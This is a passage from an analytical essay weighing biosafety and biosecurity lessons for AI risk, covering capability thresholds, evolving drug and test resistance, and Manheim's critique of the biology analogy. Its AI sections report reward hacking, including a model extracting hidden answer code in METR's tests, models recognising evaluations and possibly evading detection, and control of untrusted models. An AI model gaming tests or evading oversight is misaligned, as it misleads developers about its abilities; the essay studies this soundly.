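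The suspensions that began in 2025 suggest that broad wording can cover research whose danger is disputed. Huxiu's *Why the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial* (2026), a Chinese account, says about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis. Critics point out that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable, so an escape would be unlikely to start a sudden pandemic. But tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and a strain that resisted every drug would be serious. Both sides could agree to judge research by its possible harm and still disagree about these projects.

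RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) proposes that all agencies use the same objective, published criteria. This would make decisions more consistent and more predictable for scientists. But the criteria might share some of the weaknesses of a list, because they would reflect the dangers that people understood when they wrote them. Reviewers could add examples and update them every year, which would be less elegant than one general definition but probably easier to use.

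### Whether nearly everything is dual use

Evans goes further and argues that *all* research is dual use. He thinks governments put substantial resources into projects they already know might be worrying and hardly any into the rest, so new dangers are most likely to appear where nobody is looking. He wants scientists and funders to consider security throughout every project, with help from social scientists and people who have had little say in such decisions. He still says lists of known dangers have "very limited, though still essential, utility".

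He is right that a label such as "of concern" can make everything else look safe. The drug company's models were a good example, because they involved no pathogens and their purpose was to protect patients. But if all research is dual use, the phrase no longer helps a committee decide what to read first. A paper on bread yeast and a paper on making bird flu spread between mammals may both have harmful uses, but a committee with limited time should review the bird flu paper first.

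The objection is therefore stronger against a yes-or-no classification than against a ranking. An institution could ask every scientist a few short questions and reserve a full review for the projects with the worst possible outcomes. That would catch some unexpected cases without sending every yeast experiment to a national board. It would also fit Evans's view that the known dangers still need attention.

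### Capability thresholds for AI

AI developers use a similar approach when they set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A developer tests what a model can do and compares the results with a description of dangerous abilities. The developer can do this without knowing who will use the model or whether the model will pursue aims of its own. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels worked partly this way.

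The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for abilities such as hacking. A model is at the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier or more effective, and at "Critical" if it could open up entirely new ones. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra might reach this level because it can find and exploit weaknesses in well-protected computer systems with little human help. The victim's losses might be the same whether a criminal asked for such an attack, an engineer started one by giving a careless instruction, or the model started one to reach a goal that nobody gave it.

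OpenAI restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. These measures mainly guard against misuse. But Reuters reported that OpenAI had also paused internal work with Astra in August that did not meet its strengthened controls. Controls on internal work can reduce the risk from theft, from an engineer's mistake and from the model itself.

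The 2025 framework also lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model. So AI companies face the same limit as laboratory committees. A company can tell from the threshold that a model needs strong protection, but it must still work out which protections suit each route to harm.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones that could do even more damage. Both describe deliberate harm, but a model at either level would have the same knowledge when it helped an honest scientist, so a capability threshold can draw attention to accidents as well as attacks. A safeguard against attacks may not prevent accidents, though. Suppose a company answers dangerous biology questions only for approved researchers. This would probably stop a terrorist, but a careless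 researcher might easily get approval and then follow the model's advice in a badly equipped laboratory.

A threshold can also make a gradual increase in danger look like a single step. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both can be true because a model can give experts real help without enabling a new kind of catastrophe. But someone who knew only that the model was below CB-2 might think it much less dangerous than it was.

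Thresholds are least useful for harms that require no exceptional ability. A simple model could give thousands of patients bad advice about their medicines, or approve the wrong payments at a bank. Each error might be minor, and no test for weapons or advanced hacking would reveal the problem. A small specialised model can also fall outside a company's system, as the drug company's models probably would have, because developers usually write thresholds with large general models in mind. Developers can also test only for dangers they have already thought of, which is the same problem as the out-of-date pathogen list.

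Classifying work by harm doesn't remove the need to judge intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that included five cases from biology. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, describes the argument that followed. One critic worried that companies could decide for themselves which research was dangerous and shut it down. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence, said nobody could tell from the report whether the work belonged to a state weapons programme, and he would want to know about the researchers' publications, institutions and funding. Wain-Hobson replies that the users had tried to hide who they were and get around the safeguards, which honest researchers would have little reason to do. Their behaviour is evidence about their intent, even if the work first drew scrutiny because it was dangerous.

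Ability is also only part of what makes a model dangerous. Two models may be equally good at breaking into computers, but one stays within its assigned task and the other goes beyond it. A test of hacking skill would put both at the same level. A company would have good reason to give the second model less freedom, and would need to study how that model behaves, including when it has a chance to get around the controls.

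## The case for a separate category of hazards that adapt

A safeguard can stop working even though nobody has damaged it or tried to defeat it. Six years after penicillin came into use, most British hospital samples of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections, were resistant to it. The bacteria had changed because doctors were using the drug, without any spill, theft or decline in the drug's quality.

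The argument for a separate category starts with *adaptive hazards*, which change in response to the measures used against them, with or without intent. If misaligned AI systems behave this way, the methods of biosafety officers and security officers may not suit them very well.

### How a drug selects for resistance

As bacteria multiply in a patient, they make copying errors, or mutations, so they differ slightly from one another. By chance, a few of these differences may protect against a drug the patient hasn't taken yet. When the patient takes it, the protected bacteria survive and multiply, and their descendants inherit the protection. This is natural selection, and it doesn't require any bacterium to detect the drug.

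Suppose a patient has a billion (10⁹) bacteria, and each has a 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of being resistant to drug A. The expected number of resistant bacteria is

10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10.

Drug B is just as good, so about 10 bacteria resist that one. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, the chance that a single bacterium has both is 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁶, and the expected number with both is

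10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻⁷.

In other words, only about one such patient in 10 million would have a bacterium that could survive both drugs at once.

Now suppose the doctor gives drug A first and keeps drug B in reserve. About 10 bacteria survive and grow back to a billion, all resistant to A. New mutations occur during the regrowth, so about 10 of the new billion also resist B. When the doctor switches to drug B, those 10 survive.

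| Stage | Bacteria | Resistant to A | Resistant to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 1 billion | 10 | 1 in 10 million patients has one |
| Just after drug A | 10 | 10 | 1 in 10 million patients has one |
| After regrowth | 1 billion | 1 billion | 10 |

The patient has taken the same two drugs, but the order has turned a remote possibility into the expected result. Real patients do better than this because the immune system can often deal with a few survivors. The first calculation resembles the one for a laboratory's two barriers, except that spores that get past one filter don't multiply until some can get past the next.

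The figure of 10⁻⁷ depends on independence, which can fail in several ways. A single mutation may protect against both drugs (cross-resistance). If such mutations occur at a rate of 10⁻⁸, about 10 bacteria will survive the combination, and the second drug adds nothing. The patient may also have caught an infection that already resists drug A, so the calculation starts from the last row of the table. Or the patient may forget one of the drugs for two weeks and so take them in sequence.

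Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, describe a case of the first kind in fish farms. A vaccine protected salmon and related fish against a bacterial disease by provoking several immune responses at once, but in four separate lineages of the bacterium, a single mutation was enough to evade them. Drug combinations have nevertheless improved the treatment of HIV and tuberculosis, largely by preventing resistance from evolving within patients who take all their medicine.

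### Why vaccines outlast drugs

Vaccines also put pathogens under pressure to change, yet most human vaccines have kept working for decades. Kennedy and Read offer two explanations, both of which follow from the arithmetic above.

A vaccinated person's immune system attacks an infection while it is small. Patients usually take a drug once they feel ill, when the pathogens are already numerous and varied. In monkeys, measles vaccination cut the amount of virus at least a thousandfold. If the patient in the example had a million bacteria instead of a billion, the expected number resistant to drug A would fall from 10 to 0.01, so only about one patient in 100 would have any resistant bacteria.

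Vaccines also provoke immune responses against many parts of a pathogen, whereas a drug often blocks a single chemical step. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person may have about 100 different antibodies against the toxin, which together work like a combination of 100 drugs. Other people have different antibodies, so a variant that escapes one person's immune system may do badly against the next person's.

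The HIV drug zidovudine shows how much timing matters. The virus routinely becomes resistant when patients with established infections take the drug alone, but taking it soon after an exposure at work reduced healthcare workers' risk of infection fivefold.

Kennedy and Read count three human vaccines that pathogens have evolved to resist, those against hepatitis B, whooping cough and pneumococcal disease, and argue that each lacked at least one of the two advantages. The hepatitis B vaccine, for example, relies almost entirely on one small target. This fits their theory, but they looked for the missing advantage after they knew which vaccines resistance had evolved to. Predicting the next failure would be a better test, and they think it may be possible. They also acknowledge that scientists may have succeeded in making vaccines mainly against pathogens that can't easily change. That would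 make vaccines look more durable than they are, although Kennedy and Read suspect that their two factors would explain this pattern too.

Pathogens can change for reasons other than medicine. The flu virus changes so often that manufacturers have to update the vaccine regularly, and it would keep changing even if nobody were vaccinated. Calling a hazard adaptive therefore requires some evidence that the countermeasure contributed to the change.

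### Marek's disease in chickens

Such evidence can be hard to get, as research on Marek's disease shows. A contagious virus causes the disease, which gives chickens tumours and paralysis. Farmers have vaccinated against it since 1970. The vaccines keep birds alive but don't stop them from catching the virus or passing it on, so researchers call them "leaky". Over the second half of the twentieth century, the virus became much more lethal to unvaccinated birds.

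One possible reason is that a very lethal virus normally limits its own spread by killing its host quickly, and a leaky vaccine removes that limit. Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) tested this idea with existing strains of the virus in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*. They divided 200 chicks into ten groups, vaccinated half of the groups, and exposed one vaccinated and one unvaccinated group to each of five strains. The mildest strain killed 60% of its unvaccinated birds over two months. The two most lethal strains killed all of theirs within ten days, before the birds had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds exposed to those two strains shed less virus each day but lived for weeks, so they shed far more in total.

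In a second experiment, the researchers housed infected birds with healthy, unvaccinated companions. Unvaccinated birds infected with one of the two most lethal strains died without infecting any of their companions, but when the infected birds were vaccinated, all of their companions caught the virus and died.

The experiments by Read and colleagues show that vaccination is enough to keep very lethal strains circulating today. The researchers say their results do not show that vaccination made the virus more lethal in the first place. Poultry farming changed in other ways over the same period. For instance, chickens raised for meat now live half as long as they used to, which would also favour a virus that acts fast.

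Other researchers dispute how far the theory extends. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, point out that it relies heavily on one assumed trade-off between how well a virus spreads, how often it kills and how fast its hosts recover. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* even found that unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill after contact with vaccinated infected birds than with unvaccinated infected birds, as the review *Livestock disease resilience* reports. The two sets of experiments may be compatible. Keeping infected birds alive is bad for their neighbours if the strain would otherwise have killed them before they could infect others. But if they would have spread the strain anyway, a vaccine that reduces the dose they pass on could help.

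The vaccines were still worth using, because they have greatly reduced farmers' losses even though the virus has evolved. But a farmer who judged them only by how many vaccinated birds survived would miss the growing danger to unvaccinated birds.

### Myxoma virus in Australian rabbits

In 1950 Australian authorities released myxoma virus to control wild rabbits. The hazard (the rabbits) and the countermeasure (the virus) both evolved.

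The original strain of myxoma virus killed 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, usually within 10 to 12 days. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that slightly weaker strains had become dominant within two years, although officials were still releasing the lethal one. A rabbit that took longer to die gave mosquitoes more time to spread the virus to other rabbits. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) reports that from 1951 to 1980 most strains killed 60 to 95% of ordinary laboratory rabbits.

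Meanwhile the wild rabbits were becoming resistant. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) compiles 37 Australian trials in which researchers exposed wild-caught rabbits to known strains of the virus. By 1961 the original strain killed only 71% of rabbits from one district in Victoria. Resistance rose quickly for about ten years, barely changed for the next ten to fifteen, and rose again after officials introduced a flea that spread the virus in winter. Cooke and colleagues suggest that the pause occurred because rabbits had become so numerous that many young ones survived the disease but starved before passing on their resistance.

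By the 1990s some strains of the virus killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original had. Kerr and colleagues interpret this as an arms race, in which the virus became more dangerous as its hosts became harder to kill. Cooke and colleagues doubt that the history fits a strict arms race, given its uneven pace.

Selection first made the virus milder and later made some strains more lethal, because it favours spread, and harm is a side effect. An adaptive hazard therefore becomes harder to predict from its past, though it doesn't always get worse.

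Researchers could follow these changes because they had kept the original virus and had laboratory rabbits with no history of the disease. Even that standard shifted when Kerr and colleagues changed supplier partway through their experiments and the new rabbits turned out to be partly resistant. They noticed quickly, partly because they had included an older strain whose effects they already knew. Without it, they might have concluded that the newer viruses were milder than they were.

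### A malaria test that misses malaria

The closest biological parallel to testing an AI system is probably a malaria test. Most rapid tests used in Africa detect HRP2, a protein that the deadliest malaria parasite, *Plasmodium falciparum*, normally releases into the blood. Some parasites have lost the gene for this protein. They still cause malaria, but the test may come back negative.

In Ethiopia, health workers are supposed to confirm malaria with a rapid test or a microscope before they treat it. A patient whose parasites lack HRP2, the protein the test detects, may test negative and go home without treatment, and mosquitoes can carry those parasites to other people. Patients with ordinary parasites test positive and get drugs. Relying on a single test gives the parasites it misses an advantage, even if they are no better at infecting people.

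*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (Feleke, Reichert and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 12,572 people with symptoms at 108 health facilities. Each person was given two rapid tests for the protein HRP2, one of which also looked for a second protein of the same parasite. Of the 2,714 people who tested positive for this parasite, 361 had no sign of HRP2 on either test. The researchers analyzed the genes of a subset and estimated that tests for HRP2 alone would miss 9.7% of cases because the parasite lacked the gene for that protein. The figure was 14.9% in the Tigray region and 1.1% in Gambella. Parasites without the gene also had unusually similar DNA around the gap, which suggests that they had recently spread from one origin under strong selection.

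Rapid tests didn't create these parasites. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found them in samples taken before the tests were in wide use, much as a few bacteria resist a drug before anyone takes it. The tests also can't be the only thing that favours these parasites, which are common in South America, where doctors have rarely relied on rapid tests to decide on treatment.

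The problem was worse in neighbouring Eritrea. In a 2016 survey, 21 of 26 malaria patients at one hospital and 10 of 24 at another had parasites without the gene, according to *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum*. The government withdrew the tests that year. The replacement system starts by testing for a different protein, which all malaria parasites make.

If the test had been favouring these parasites, their share should have fallen after 2016. *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* (Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports the deletion in 9.4% of 715 samples from 2019, a much lower share than in the earlier survey. However, the figures come from different places, because the two hospitals in the earlier survey had so few malaria patients in 2019 that they supplied no samples. The researchers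 say the decline may be real or may reflect differences in sampling and laboratory methods.

### Neither a threat nor an ordinary hazard

Before Eritrean officials suspected the parasite, they tried to explain the false negatives by looking for faulty tests and staff mistakes, as a biosafety officer might if a ventilated cabinet failed. They found neither. A security officer could have looked for someone who had tampered with the tests, but nobody had.

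The malaria parasite isn't a threat in the sense used in laboratory security, because it has no intentions. Criminal penalties can't deter it, and colleagues can't report warning signs of a motive. But it differs from an ordinary hazard, which stays the same when people take precautions. An air filter that passes its yearly test should still stop anthrax spores. A malaria test can pass every quality check at the factory and still miss a growing share of patients as the parasite adapts.

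The main job with an adaptive hazard is to keep checking whether the safeguards still work, using a method other than the safeguards themselves. WHO's rule for malaria is that a country should change its rapid tests when missing HRP2 genes in the parasite cause the tests to miss more than 5% of cases. Unlike the many rules in a biosafety manual for replacing worn-out equipment, this rule applies to tests that have no defect. *Low frequency of Plasmodium falciparum hrp2/3 deletions from symptomatic infections* reports that Ethiopia and Eritrea have switched tests, while the missing genes remain uncommon at a clinic in Kilifi, Kenya.

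The category describes a situation more than an organism. *Staphylococcus* is an adaptive hazard in a hospital full of patients on antibiotics, but an ordinary one in a frozen tube, where it doesn't multiply or evolve. Anyone sorting hazards this way would have to consider what is acting on a hazard as well as the hazard itself.

### Selection in AI training

Developers train AI models partly by giving them tasks, scoring their attempts and adjusting the models to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. This process has the same elements as natural selection, because the attempts vary, the score determines which ones count as successes, and the adjustment spreads whatever the successes have in common.

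A score is only a measure of what the developers want, so a model can get a high score in a way that doesn't achieve the purpose of the task. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, a model asked to repair a program might instead alter it to recognise the automatic tests and give the expected answers, without fixing the fault.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a programming task. Fifty solve the problem, ten exploit a flaw in the tests, and 940 fail. If the score records only whether the tests passed, training rewards 60 attempts. Cheating makes up 1% of all attempts but about 17% of the rewarded ones. On a harder task, where no honest attempt succeeds, every rewarded attempt is a cheat, so training selects for cheating in the way that an antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria.

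Developers can also select among versions of a model after training. If they produce five versions and release the one with the best test results, they may have chosen the version that programs best or the one that best exploits the tests. This selection is weaker because five versions offer much less variety than a billion bacteria, but it can favour the same behaviour.

Misalignment belongs with adaptive hazards because the usual responses to accidents and to malice can both fail against it. A model that has learned to pass tests instead of writing good code is misaligned, even if neither the model nor its developers meant any harm. More testing, the usual response to an accident, would reward the cheating more often if the extra tests had the same flaw and their results fed back into training. Looking for a culprit wouldn't help either, because the fault is in the scoring.

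Some misalignment doesn't belong in a category of hazards that adapt. Google DeepMind counts a loan-approval system with a learned bias as misaligned, but the bias may be the same after the bank starts checking for it. Because such a bias doesn't adapt, ordinary testing is a good way to find it.

### How METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

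METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task had ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by this model at a higher rate than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated those attempts.

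| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The first estimate is about a day and a half of human work, and the last is nearly seven working weeks. Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining data can't settle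 the question.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based on other test results and the general trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

These results are good evidence that a test score can fail to reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because METR observed the finished model and not its training. One would expect this cheating if training had rewarded shortcuts, but METR notes that the wording of the tasks and the prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. Clearer instructions might have reduced some of what it counted as cheating.

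Malaria researchers dealt with a similar problem by using a second test that didn't depend on the missing protein. An AI developer could likewise keep some tests out of training, so that the model's behaviour can't have adapted to them. It could also run an older, well-understood model through every new test, as Kerr and colleagues did with their older virus, to see whether the test itself has changed. And it could decide in advance how much cheating would make a test unusable. METR made that judgement about its time-horizon estimate only after it had the results.

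Using several different tests at once should work better than using one at a time, for the same reason that using two drugs together does. If developers use one test until the model learns to exploit it, then replace it with another, they may end up with a model that can exploit both. But the tests need different weaknesses. If they all read their results from the same file, a model that learns to edit that file can pass every test, which is the equivalent of cross-resistance.

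### Whether to treat the system as an adversary

A malaria parasite that evades a test by lacking HRP2 lacks it in every patient, tested or not, so a researcher who samples enough blood with another method will find it. A capable AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested and act differently when it isn't. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, which no pathogen can do. METR warns that if future models show far fewer problems, one possible explanation is that they have learned to evade detection.

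Pathogens also can't plan. The figure of one patient in 10 million was based on the assumption that resistance to each drug arises by chance. A model that understands two safeguards could look for a way past both at once, and multiplying the probabilities would then be as misleading as it is for an insider in a laboratory. A model also doesn't have to wait for a new generation. If one approach fails, it may try another within the same task, even after its developers have stopped training it.

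In some respects AI developers have an easier job than doctors. They choose what training rewards, so they can repair a faulty test and then penalise the behaviour it used to reward. They can also return to an earlier version of the model, whereas doctors can't bring back the *Staphylococcus* strains of 1940.

These differences support the rival view that developers should treat a possibly misaligned system as an adversary. Shah and colleagues take roughly this position when they recommend handling it like an untrusted insider. Supporters can argue that developers who prepare for an opponent who plans will also be ready for a system that only stumbles on loopholes, but that preparing for blind evolution won't make them ready for a planner. If the harm could be very large, it seems sensible to prepare for the harder case.

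This is a good argument about how much access to give a system, but it is less helpful for improving the system. If a company responds to reward hacking only with tighter permissions and more guards, training may keep rewarding the behaviour that made them necessary. Public health officials might make a similar mistake if they treated resistant bacteria purely as invaders and spent their money on isolation wards while doctors kept prescribing one drug at a time.

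The two approaches also lead to different predictions. Selection can adapt a model only to safeguards that influenced its training or the choice of which version to release. If a model gets past a new safeguard only after further training, selection is enough to explain it. If it regularly gets past new safeguards on the first attempt, chance variation is a poor explanation, and it makes more sense to treat the model as something that plans. Even then, training may have given it a general skill at finding loopholes by rewarding it for exploiting many small ones. Its developers would need the defences they use against an insider, and they would still have to correct the scoring that taught it the skill.

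## The case against using biology as a model for AI

In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim, who writes about catastrophic risks, argues that the differences between biological risk and AI risk are much more compelling than the similarities. He therefore doubts an assumption behind the arguments so far, that people who work on AI can learn something from laboratories. He means all biological risk, including natural pandemics, and he doesn't discuss the distinction between biosafety and biosecurity. But if he is right, that distinction could be a poor guide for AI even if it works well in laboratories.

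### Bodies, defences and rules

Manheim starts with the *attack surface*, meaning all the places where something can do damage. A pathogen has to infect a host, and he thinks human bodies are a fairly stable target, with evolved defences that scientists understand better every year. An AI system could do harm through people's bodies, but also through computers, courts, governments, power supplies or the economy. Few of these have proved robust, and nobody built them to withstand this kind of attack.

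Readers challenged the biological half of this in the comments. One pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and Manheim replied that other hosts are much like human ones in this respect. Another doubted that any immunologist would call the field well understood, and said that an immunologist asked whether a new vaccine might make the immune system attack the patient's own body would recommend laboratory tests and then trials. Manheim answered that biologists at least know which tests to run, whereas AI developers can't verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment gives little evidence about later misuse. This difference seems more useful than the number of targets, because both biosafety and biosecurity rely on checking whether a safeguard works.

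Biological attacks can also do damage well beyond the people they infect. After the 2001 anthrax letters, 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics and decontaminating the postal buildings cost over $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. A well-defined target does not always favour the defender, either. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes a 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, who concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. Manheim is still right that AI can fail in more ways. A biosafety officer mostly watches for exposures and illness. An AI accident might be a blackout, a wrong diagnosis or a deleted database, and no single specialist would recognise all three.

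Manheim contrasts the established field of reducing biological risks with the new field of reducing AI risks. He says the world spends tens of trillions of dollars a year on health, and governments have at times redirected much of this towards pandemics. The figure seems to include nearly all medical care, so it overstates spending on stopping outbreaks. Decades of work have made laboratory accidents much rarer, and a treaty bans biological weapons. For AI, he counted at most a few thousand people working on mitigation and, optimistically, tens of millions of dollars in yearly funding. He described the defences as almost entirely theoretical.

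He describes breaches of the weapons ban in recent decades as a few small, unsuccessful attempts. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* broadly supports him on terrorism, counting only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters. But those letters did kill people, and the Soviet programme behind the Sverdlovsk outbreak was an enormous breach, though an older one. Some treaty members still suspect each other of developing biological weapons, according to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*.

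Biological attacks may also be rare less because of safeguards than because few people want to carry one out. Manheim himself told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism of any kind. If the reason is mostly that few people want to attack, the biological record can't show that the same safeguards would work for AI, which many more people try to misuse.

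Manheim's last contrast is about reporting and safety standards. Doctors and laboratories have to report certain diseases, and they know which body to tell. Laboratories also have clear safety standards that largely work when people follow them, and researchers generally accept them because the precautions protect the researchers themselves. When he wrote, AI had no body to receive reports, no agreed list of what to report and no duty to follow a safety standard.

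### What has changed since he wrote

Some of this is out of date, at least in Europe. Manheim mentioned the EU's AI Act as a recent effort with unclear effects. According to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, the Act now bans some uses, such as social scoring, and makes developers of general-purpose models document technical details for regulators. An AI Office oversees those developers, national authorities oversee other systems, and a panel of 60 independent experts helps evaluate the risks. Companies that break the rules face fines. The EU also requires reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful models, so Manheim's claim that nobody receives such reports is no longer true there.

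The Act doesn't follow the laboratory division between safety and security, either. Its examples of systemic risk from advanced models include biological and chemical threats, cyber offences and loss of human control, so the same office has to deal with both deliberate attacks and systems that people can no longer control.

His claim about international law has held up better. The Council of Europe opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, to come into force. By September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report. Signatories must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Even in force, it would be a general commitment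 to human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than a ban on a class of weapons.

Countries have yet to agree on a ban even for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, which might seem an easier case. A week of UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating binding rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for blocking stronger language.

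The lack of a ban makes "misuse" harder to define for AI than for biology. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agree not to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents without a protective or other peaceful justification. The treaty therefore separates legitimate from prohibited work by purpose, and nearly every government has accepted that rule. Governments have no comparable agreement on which purposes are illegitimate for AI. An army that uses an AI system to select targets might call this ordinary defence, while a campaigner calls it misuse. A proposal published by NTI would extend the definition of a biological weapon to digital systems designed to produce biological agents for hostile purposes. That would bring only one kind of AI misuse under an existing ban.

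Most of the changes concern institutions, as do two of Manheim's three contrasts. A lack of institutions is a weak reason for ignoring biology. Biology once had similar gaps, since American laboratories could mail plague bacteria to each other without registering until the 1990s. People in a young field may also have more to learn from an old one than people in a mature field do. Manheim's point about personal safety is harder to dismiss because new laws don't change it. A technician who skips a precaution may be the first to fall ill, while an engineer who releases a faulty model will probably be unharmed, so a rule that relies on staff protecting themselves will be weaker in an AI company.

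### Whether an analogy can be bad in general

A commenter called Steve objected to weighing similarities against differences. He said that asking whether he and Manheim were more alike than different was meaningless without a context. In a conversation about anatomy they are almost identical, but in one about films they may have little in common. Similarly, a comparison between AI and biology may be good for one argument and bad for another, and an overall score would not help anyone decide whether it suits a particular argument.

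Steve worried that people would use Manheim's post to dismiss reasonable arguments. For example, someone might argue that governments could neglect AI risks even after a serious warning, because they have underinvested in pandemic defences since Covid. This argument depends on how governments behave after a disaster, so it doesn't matter that pathogens infect bodies and AI systems run on computers. An opponent could still cite the post's title to dismiss it.

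Manheim replied that careful reasoners can separate the relevant similarities from the rest, but in his experience many people don't. He accepted the argument that Covid shows the value of acting early against something that grows exponentially, but he strongly opposed general claims, such as that AI needs to be regulated the way pathogens are. When another commenter defended the biological comparison as the quickest way to explain AI risk to a beginner, he said people should stop using such shortcuts. Steve thought this was impossible, since people understand anything new by comparing it with something they know, and even "AI runs on computer chips" makes them think of other things that run on chips.

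Manheim and Steve disagreed less than their argument suggests. Manheim writes in the post that differences are a reason for caution but not enough to reject parallel approaches, and he offered to add "often" to the title, which Steve considered an improvement. Steve is right on the logic, because counting differences can't show that a particular lesson fails. Manheim's claim is about how people behave, and he gives no detailed case of a policy that went wrong because of the analogy, though one is easy to imagine. Someone who knows the laboratory levels and hears that a company uses "level 3" safeguards may picture a sealed room when the company means a filter on answers and tighter control of its files.

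### Differences that affect the categories

Some differences between pathogens and AI models matter because they change what counts as an accident, a theft or an insider. Both can be copied, but a thief needs skill and equipment to grow bacteria, whereas copying a model's files costs almost nothing and gives an exact duplicate, including any faults. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, and its copies together hold ten million conversations a day, that one flaw produces about ten dangerous answers daily. A laboratory would investigate ten needlestick injuries separately, but those ten answers may be a single accident for the developer to investigate.

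A model, unlike a laboratory organism, is also both an agent and a product. In a laboratory, the organism and the technician with the key are separate, but an AI agent with a company's passwords fills both roles. The company therefore has to stop outsiders from stealing the model and also limit what the model does with its own access. Strict containment is also much more expensive for the company, which earns money by letting people use the model, than for a hospital, which loses little by keeping *Shigella* in a freezer.

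This objection doesn't apply equally to all AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that models built for biological design have no notion of intent and can't refuse a request. Protection has to come mostly from external controls, much as it does for a culture in a freezer. A laboratory comparison may therefore suit a protein-design tool better than an assistant that can refuse some requests and carry out others by itself.

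AI developers can also change the hazard. A biosafety officer has to accept *Shigella* more or less as it is, because the hospital needs the real bacterium to recognise the disease, but a developer can retrain a model that behaves badly and replace it for every user at once. This works only while the developer controls the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that once a developer openly releases the weights, nobody can enforce monitoring, screening of answers or withdrawal of access. The developer can repair a copy on its own servers but can do almost nothing about an identical copy on a stranger's computer, so the two can need different treatment, which a division of risks by intent would miss.

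### Learning from cybersecurity instead

Some researchers think biology itself needs to borrow from cybersecurity. Azmine Toushik Wasi and a co-author argue this in *Perspective: Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety*, a poster at a December 2025 NeurIPS workshop on biosecurity safeguards. They say that fixed lists can stop known threats but will struggle with new pathogens designed using AI.

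According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, companies that make DNA to order apply special safeguards when a customer orders a select agent or, for international orders, an export-controlled item. These two categories cover about 150 items, but not a dangerous organism that a design tool has just produced.

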